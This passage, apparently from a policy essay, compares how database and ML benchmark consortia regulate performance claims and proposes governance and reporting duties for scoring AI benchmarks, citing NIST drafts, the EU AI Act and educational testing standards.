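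In MLPerf's closed division, everyone must use essentially the same model, so that differences in speed come from the system. The open division allows other models and methods, which leaves room for new ideas but makes comparisons harder. Companies submit results by a common deadline and review each other's results before MLCommons publishes them.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* restrict how companies publicize their results. A company may not compare an MLPerf result with a result from any other test. If two MLPerf results differ in version, division, number of chips or review status, the text, table or figure must make this clear. Anyone comparing an open result with a closed one must identify every way the open one fails to meet the closed rules. A company that skipped the review must print "unverified" next to each score.

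Anyone may report a violation, and the offender has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can issue a public statement, refuse future submissions or permanently mark a result as non-compliant.

### Written by vendors, and expensive

The companies policed by these consortia also write the rules. The TPC's second benchmark, TPC-B, left out the network and terminals, as had TP1, the earlier test that helped cause the trouble with benchmark claims. Makers of servers and database software wanted TPC-B because it resembled what they sold. Opponents warned that it would inflate reported speeds and lower reported prices, but the TPC approved it in 1990. The lowest price on TPC-B eventually fell to $254 per tps, though that figure left out equipment that TPC-A included.

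Experts could sometimes resist such pressure. After the council released its next benchmark, TPC-C, one vendor argued repeatedly for weaker protection between transactions running at the same time. Gray canceled other plans to attend a meeting in San Diego, where he argued that the change would allow incorrect results. According to DeWitt and Levine, he won the argument.

Vendors also tuned for the tests. The top TPC-A score rose 111-fold in about four years, which Shanley attributes partly to real improvements and partly to "gamesmanship". Some of the tuning helped customers. For example, Sybase replaced four exchanges of messages with one by letting programs run inside the database, and its competitors copied the idea. But DeWitt and Levine think the contest led the main vendors to neglect complex queries for a decade, leaving that market to specialists such as Teradata.

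Auditors have a conflict of interest too, since the company they audit chooses and pays them. The council limits the risk by certifying auditors and letting rivals challenge what they approve.

Taking part is expensive. Tim Witham, who managed performance testing at the computer maker Sequent, told Computer Business Review that benchmarking was "a game we have to play". About two years after its first official result, TPC-D had only 28, which Shanley attributes to the benchmark's youth, cost and complexity. Small companies must find such costs hardest to meet, although Shanley doesn't say how many stayed away.

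Revising a standard by committee can take many years. The council approved TPC-C in 1992. Its data was random, so vendors could split it across parts of a machine without losing the speed they would lose with real data. TPC-E, a successor that dealt with this problem, arrived only in 2007 (IT Jungle, 2007). MLPerf moves faster because it publishes results in regular rounds and can change its tests between them. MLCommons (2026) added two training benchmarks in June.

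### What would work for language models

SPEC's split between base and peak scores would transfer easily to AI evaluations. A developer could report a peak score from any method it likes, provided it also publishes a base score from one attempt with a standard prompt. Under this rule, Google would have had to show on its Gemini Ultra page that GPT-4 led under the simpler method, and xAI would have had to include Grok 3's lower single-attempt score in its chart.

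Rules on price and disclosure would also work for AI evaluations. A developer can report the cost of a run, the prompt, the number of attempts and the software around the model without revealing how it trained the model. The TPC's rule that tested products must be commercially available would have kept Meta from advertising an Arena rank for a version of Maverick it hadn't released. AI developers could check many of their rivals' claims more easily than database vendors could, because they can often buy access to the model and rerun the test.

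Other rules depend on products that stay the same. If a company changes or withdraws a model it runs on its own servers, nobody can repeat the test. Downloadable weights avoid this, and fixed, dated versions help for as long as the developer keeps them available. Randomness is a smaller problem. Training times also vary from run to run, and MLPerf handles this by dropping the fastest and slowest runs and averaging the rest.

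The TPC can publish its whole test because advance access to the questions does little to improve a database's results, whereas a language model may memorize the answers. A maintainer who keeps the questions private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, loses the scrutiny that made TPC challenges effective. Certified auditors could provide some of that scrutiny, since TPC auditors already work under confidentiality.

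A ban on benchmark specials would be the hardest to enforce. Outsiders could identify and discuss Oracle's option because it was a separate feature, but training aimed at a benchmark leaves no such feature. An auditor would need access to the training data and would still have to judge why the developer chose it.

### Rules for safety claims, but not for ability

MLCommons has extended its publicity rules to language models in one area, safety. Its AILuminate benchmark uses more than 24,000 test prompts per language and gives chatbots grades such as "Very Good". MLCommons administers the official test, so developers don't choose the settings. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow developers to quote only official results. Developers must state the version and language, and may compare their results only with official results for the same version and language. They can practice on other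 versions but may not publish those scores.

That rule prevents a company from advertising the best of its practice runs. It also bars independent researchers from publishing unofficial AILuminate results, which is uncomfortably close to what the old database licenses did. The TPC has a milder rule that lets people publish results from tests based on its own if they include a disclaimer that the results aren't comparable with official ones.

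No consortium reviews launch claims about MMLU, AIME or SWE-bench in this way. The TPC and MLCommons enforce their rules largely through trademarks, and most of the academic tests that developers quote have no owner who polices the use of the name. To form a consortium, developers would also have to agree on which tests to cover. Database vendors were already arguing over the same benchmark when they founded the TPC, but most of the benchmarks that leading AI developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements.

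## Who should govern scoring rules

A maintainer can improve a scoring rule without waiting for a consortium. Epoch AI, for example, could easily publish a score for SimpleQA Verified that penalizes wrong answers. But a maintainer who adds a penalty when others don't may lose users, because developers whose models guess a lot would see their scores fall and could quote other benchmarks instead.

### The risk of moving first

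An example with invented numbers shows how this risk can keep a poor rule in place. Ten developers run two benchmarks, both scored by accuracy. Each maintainer gets one point for every developer that runs its benchmark, and values a better measurement at three points. If only one maintainer adds a penalty, six developers drop that benchmark, and the maintainer gets four points for the remaining developers and three for the better measurement, a total of seven instead of ten. If both maintainers add the penalty, developers have no more lenient benchmark to switch to, so all ten keep running both and each maintainer gets 13 points.

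| A maintainer's choice | Points if the other keeps accuracy | Points if the other adds a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accuracy | 10 | 10 |
| Add a penalty | 7 | 13 |

Both maintainers would prefer 13 points to 10, but neither wants to go first. Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt. If a maintainer thinks the other will switch with probability q, switching is worth 7(1 − q) + 13q points on average, which exceeds 10 when q is above one half. More generally, if d developers would abandon a benchmark that switched alone and the better measurement is worth v points, switching pays when

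q > 1 − v/d.

Once both maintainers have switched, neither gains by going back. A coordinator would therefore only have to persuade each one that the other will switch on the agreed date, and would not need the power to punish anyone.

If the maintainers compete for attention, their agreement has to be enforced. A launch chart has room for only some benchmarks, so one that went back to scoring by accuracy might become more prominent because it alone offered flattering scores. If that prominence were worth more than three points, each maintainer would do better with accuracy whatever the other did, so both would have reason to break a voluntary agreement.

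The problem disappears if buyers demand the stricter rule. Suppose the customers of all but two developers want to see penalized scores, so only those two developers would leave. A maintainer who switched alone would then get 8 + 3 = 11 points and have no reason to wait. The example also doesn't fit well when a maintainer runs the tests itself, as Artificial Analysis does. That company added a one-point penalty to AA-Omniscience without needing any developer's agreement. Developers whose models seldom guess may gain from a penalty and so have no reason to leave.

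Developers kept using SimpleQA but ignored its F-score, which suggests that the example exaggerates how many would leave. A maintainer can therefore publish a penalized score alongside accuracy with little risk, but doing so may not change much because developers can keep quoting accuracy.

### Who could set the rules

The table compares the kinds of organization that could coordinate such a change or oversee scoring rules in general. Its entries are broad judgments, and individual organizations differ.

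| Body | Independence from developers | Expertise | Speed | Funding | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Varies; some work for developers | High on their own test | Weeks | Grants or an employer | Their own benchmark |
| Commercial evaluators | Limited if developers are customers | High | Weeks | Subscriptions and private testing | Their own rankings |
| Developers acting jointly | None | High | Months | Ample | Whatever they agree to |
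| Industry consortia | Low | High | Months to years | Mostly members | Trademarks, public criticism, expulsion |
| Professional associations | High | High in testing, lower in AI | A decade or more | Mostly members | Very little |
| Independent public board | High if the law protects it | Mixed by design | Years | Public budget | Whatever the law grants |
| Government institutes and standards bodies | High, but open to political pressure | High | Months for guidance, years for standards | Mostly public | None for guidance, strong for law |

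Benchmark authors know their tests best and can correct them quickly. ARC Prize, for example, changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 within months of releasing the benchmark. But authors have little control over how others report the results, and some authors work for the companies they score. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticized how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

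Outside evaluators avoid that problem but need revenue, and their best customers are often the developers they score, as at Arena. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an evaluator for a bad score by withdrawing its business. The companies could still do so together, so the fund would work better if they committed their money for several years and had no say in who received it.

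Developers could also solve the first-mover problem directly. If the largest ones promised to report penalized scores from any benchmark that offered them, a maintainer could adopt a penalty without fear of losing those developers. They could make that promise through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body for leading AI companies. However, the Forum's August 2025 report on outside assessments deals with dangerous capabilities and safeguards, which have little to do with launch charts. The developers with the most to lose from a penalty would also have a vote on it.

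Consortia such as the TPC and MLCommons can discipline their members, but only after rivals have agreed on a common test.

### What the testing profession's standards can do

Educational testing has had professional standards since 1954. Three American associations, for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME), jointly produce *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The associations are more independent of test sellers than a consortium is of its members, and their standards are influential well beyond the United States.

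However, the professional associations that write testing standards have little power over anyone who ignores the standards. The National Research Council's *Potential Strategies for Promoting Appropriate Test Use* (1998) found that AERA and NCME had no procedures for monitoring or enforcement. APA, the psychologists' association, could apparently do no more than expel a member. Many of the school administrators and policymakers who used test results had never heard of the standards.

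Courts sometimes enforce the standards, but unpredictably. In a 1977 case, a court let South Carolina use fixed cutoff scores on a national exam to certify teachers, although the exam's developer, the Educational Testing Service, told the court this use was improper. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and in the United States they mostly depend on laws that protect particular groups. A buyer misled by an AI benchmark would rarely have a comparable claim.

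The testing standards are intentionally broad, according to the National Research Council, because professionals can reach the same goal by different acceptable methods. ETS could therefore use number-right scoring on the GRE General Test and formula scoring on the GRE Subject Tests for decades. Similarly broad standards for AI benchmarks probably wouldn't settle whether to penalize wrong answers, but they could require a benchmark's maintainer to explain the choice.

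The profession also moves too slowly for AI. The current edition of its Standards dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the committee for the next edition in June 2024, and at their 2026 meeting AERA and NCME were still inviting comments on the draft chapters, including the one on scoring. By comparison, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after the benchmark launched. In Zahner, Steedle and colleagues' *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, members asked for more on AI and automation, but guidance on using AI to test people would not necessarily apply to evaluations of AI systems.

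### A board that sets policy but doesn't run the test

Two bodies share responsibility for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what American students know. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, an independent board decides the testing schedule, the content and the achievement levels, which define how well a student must score to count as, for example, "proficient". NCES then develops and administers the tests and reports the results.

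According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *About the Board*, the board has 26 members, each in a seat reserved for a particular kind of expertise or perspective. Members may serve up to two four-year terms. *The Board's Role* adds that the law requires the board to include two governors from different parties and two state legislators from different parties. It also quotes the law's requirement that judgment be "free from inappropriate influences and special interests".

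The law only partly protects the National Assessment Governing Board's independence. *20 USC 9621* makes the board independent of the Secretary of Education, but the Secretary appoints its members. Funding also limits the board. According to its *Governing Board Legislative Roles and Responsibilities* (2024), the board manages its own budget, but the National Center for Education Statistics manages the much larger budget for the tests and carries out the optional part of the schedule only as far as resources allow.

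A board for AI benchmarks would face stronger commercial pressure than NAEP's board does. NAEP doesn't publish scores for individual students or schools, so no school can advertise its result. Federal law also requires states that want certain school funding to take part in the main reading and mathematics tests. AI developers would have no similar requirement to take part in a board's benchmarks unless a law or a large buyer imposed one.

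The division of labor would still be worth copying on a smaller scale. For example, an outside panel could decide the weights in Artificial Analysis' index and when to change the index, while the company continued to run the tests. Decisions would take longer, but a developer that dropped in the ranking after an update would have less reason to suspect the company's motives.

In the 1990s, the education researcher George Madaus and colleagues proposed a weaker kind of body. As the National Research Council describes it, their commission would monitor important testing programs and publish its judgments, but would not regulate tests or give out seals of approval. It would rely mainly on bad publicity. This might work better for AI than it would have in schools, because AI companies use benchmarks largely to gain good publicity.

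### What governments have published

Most official guidance on AI benchmarks is recent and voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, released a draft called AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI companies on testing, prepared the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

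According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST's draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to claim no more than the benchmark supports. It also covers cost control, since more reasoning can inflate performance. These practices would improve many launch posts, but they still let the evaluator decide how much credit each answer gets.

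Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the researchers behind the study of agent reliability, objects that accuracy treats all failures alike, so it can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one that occasionally deletes a database. The comment notes that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and calls for repeated trials to be a basic requirement. It also says the draft leaves out asking models how confident they are, although NIST could add this without deciding how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

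A separate NIST publication from February, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of accuracy and demonstrates its method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The same percentage can describe how a model did on the questions in a test or estimate how it would do on similar questions, and the uncertainty differs between the two. Evaluators who follow NIST's method would have to state which one they mean.

NIST's documentation guidance comes closest to a list of reporting duties. The July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), marks each item in a template as required, recommended or optional. The default template for models only recommends reporting evaluation methods, metrics and results, so a developer could conform to it without publishing any scores. It makes uncertainty estimates and outside evaluations optional. The suggestions for describing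 an outside evaluation include the evaluator's affiliation but not who paid for the work. NIST plans to submit the final version to the process that produces international ISO/IEC standards, which are also voluntary.

NIST (2026) also launched its AI Technology Evaluation program on July 24, to act as a neutral third party that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Its leaderboard is meant to show the metric, score and uncertainty for each result. The program began with three tests and results from one model, and taking part is voluntary, so it won't be able to compete with commercial rankings for some time.

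Governments coordinate some of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. Its July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A company could try to use that flexibility to defend a chart like xAI's by arguing that 64 attempts are a setting and not part of the scoring. The guidance would be clearer if it listed the number of attempts among the things that must match in any comparison.

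The network also warns that grading automatically can lead evaluators to favour abilities that a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample, much as METR did for SWE-bench Verified.

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the network. The British government set it up as a research body without a regulator's powers, but its free testing software, Inspect, includes many public benchmarks. Evaluators in a hurry will probably keep the default scoring rules. The institute might affect more evaluations by changing those defaults than by publishing advice.

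In December 2025, several independent evaluators launched an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, along with a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The standard is voluntary and deals more with relations between evaluators and developers than with how answers are scored.

### The European law on accuracy

The European Union has gone beyond guidance with Article 15 of its AI Act, which requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The rule will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in July to set these later dates.

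Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with others such as measurement authorities, but doesn't choose a metric. Recital 74, a passage that explains the law's purpose, compares this with the rules on commercial measuring instruments and asks providers to avoid misleading statements. The comparison is limited because the right measure of accuracy depends on what the buyer will do with the answers, while a kilogram is the same for every buyer.

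Much of the practical detail will come from the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC. Companies that follow standards the Commission accepts are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so a metric in one of those standards could become the default across Europe.

Article 15 wouldn't have covered the launch charts for Gemini Ultra or Grok 3, because it applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. A separate EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But that chapter is about serious risks, so a claim to be the best at competition mathematics falls largely outside it.

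### Why one official penalty would suit few users

The best reason to let maintainers keep choosing their own rules is that users need different things. Suppose an official body set the error penalty at one point, and developers trained their models to answer only when they were at least 50% sure. A pharmacist for whom an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good would want a threshold of 90%. If the model answered when it was 70% sure, the pharmacist would lose 2 points on average (0.7 − 9 × 0.3). A novelist looking for ideas might subtract only a tenth of a point for a bad one. If the model didn't answer when it was 30% sure, the novelist would miss an expected gain of 0.23 points (0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7).

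One type of product can need more than one metric. In the International Network's example, an employer that fears missing strong applicants wants a hiring tool with high recall, meaning it finds most of them. An employer with too many applicants may prefer high precision, meaning most of the applicants the tool selects are strong. Another NIST draft, AI 200-2 (2026), covers designing evaluations for particular purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

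The psychologists who drafted the 1954 testing standards rejected a seal of approval for good tests because almost any test has sound and unsound uses, and a seal couldn't distinguish between them.

Competing rules also reveal each other's faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, looked cautious on AA-Omniscience but not in Epoch AI's test. Either result alone would have been misleading. An official rule would have faults too, and developers would have a strong reason to train for it.

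This argument assumes that people can compare the results, but usually they can't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

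The settings needed to explain such differences were mostly missing. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the length limit. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. Some of the gaps may exist because volunteers enter the details in the underlying database. Even so, readers would seldom have enough information to re-score these results.

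### A short list of duties

A few reporting requirements would let maintainers keep their own scoring rules while readers apply different ones. These requirements should cover any score that a company uses in its publicity or a maintainer publishes in a ranking.

The most useful duty is to publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that anyone can calculate the score at any penalty for wrong answers. The prompt has to be published with them, because it affects how often models abstain. For coding agents, a run that ended without a submission would be the equivalent of an abstention.

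Developers should also state the number of attempts, how they chose the final answer, and how many attempts succeeded on each task. If a model passes a task in three of five runs, its average is 0.6, its pass@2 is 0.9 and its pass^2 is 0.3. Readers can calculate all three from the count for each task, but an overall average of 60% isn't enough to calculate the last two. NIST's draft already suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items, according to the Princeton University comment.

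The total cost of the run, calculated at public prices where they exist, should appear next to the score. This would show whether a higher score came from a better model or from more computing power. The cost would be approximate for unreleased models, as ARC Prize found with o3, so the developer should also give the number of tokens used.

Maintainers should announce changes to a scoring rule in advance and publish old and new scores side by side for a while. Advance notice gives developers time to tune their models to the new rule, but at least they all get the same amount of time. Maintainers should, however, correct mistakes in the answer key immediately and publish the effect on the ranking.

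The last duty is to disclose payments. A leaderboard should show which of the companies it ranks are customers, investors or donors, and developers should say when they paid for an outside evaluation. Free access to models counts as payment too, because it can be worth a lot to a small evaluator.

None of these duties requires anyone to publish test questions, which matters for evaluations of dangerous abilities. For these evaluations, the Canadian AI safety institute favors openness about aims and methods but would withhold hazardous material, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its piece.

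Even a short list takes work, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have been slow to adopt earlier documentation forms, which evaluators had to fill in by hand. The researchers' own system extracts what it can from existing records. Small academic groups should be able to meet the duties by releasing their result files, without writing a separate report.

The duties could gain force without a new regulator. NIST's documentation draft lets anyone write a stricter version of its templates that makes recommended items mandatory. A group of maintainers could write one for benchmark claims, and large buyers could then ask for it in contracts. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation for agencies buying through its USAi program. Developers that don't sell to the government could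 ignore such a requirement, but those that do would already have the figures and would find it hard to justify withholding them from other customers.
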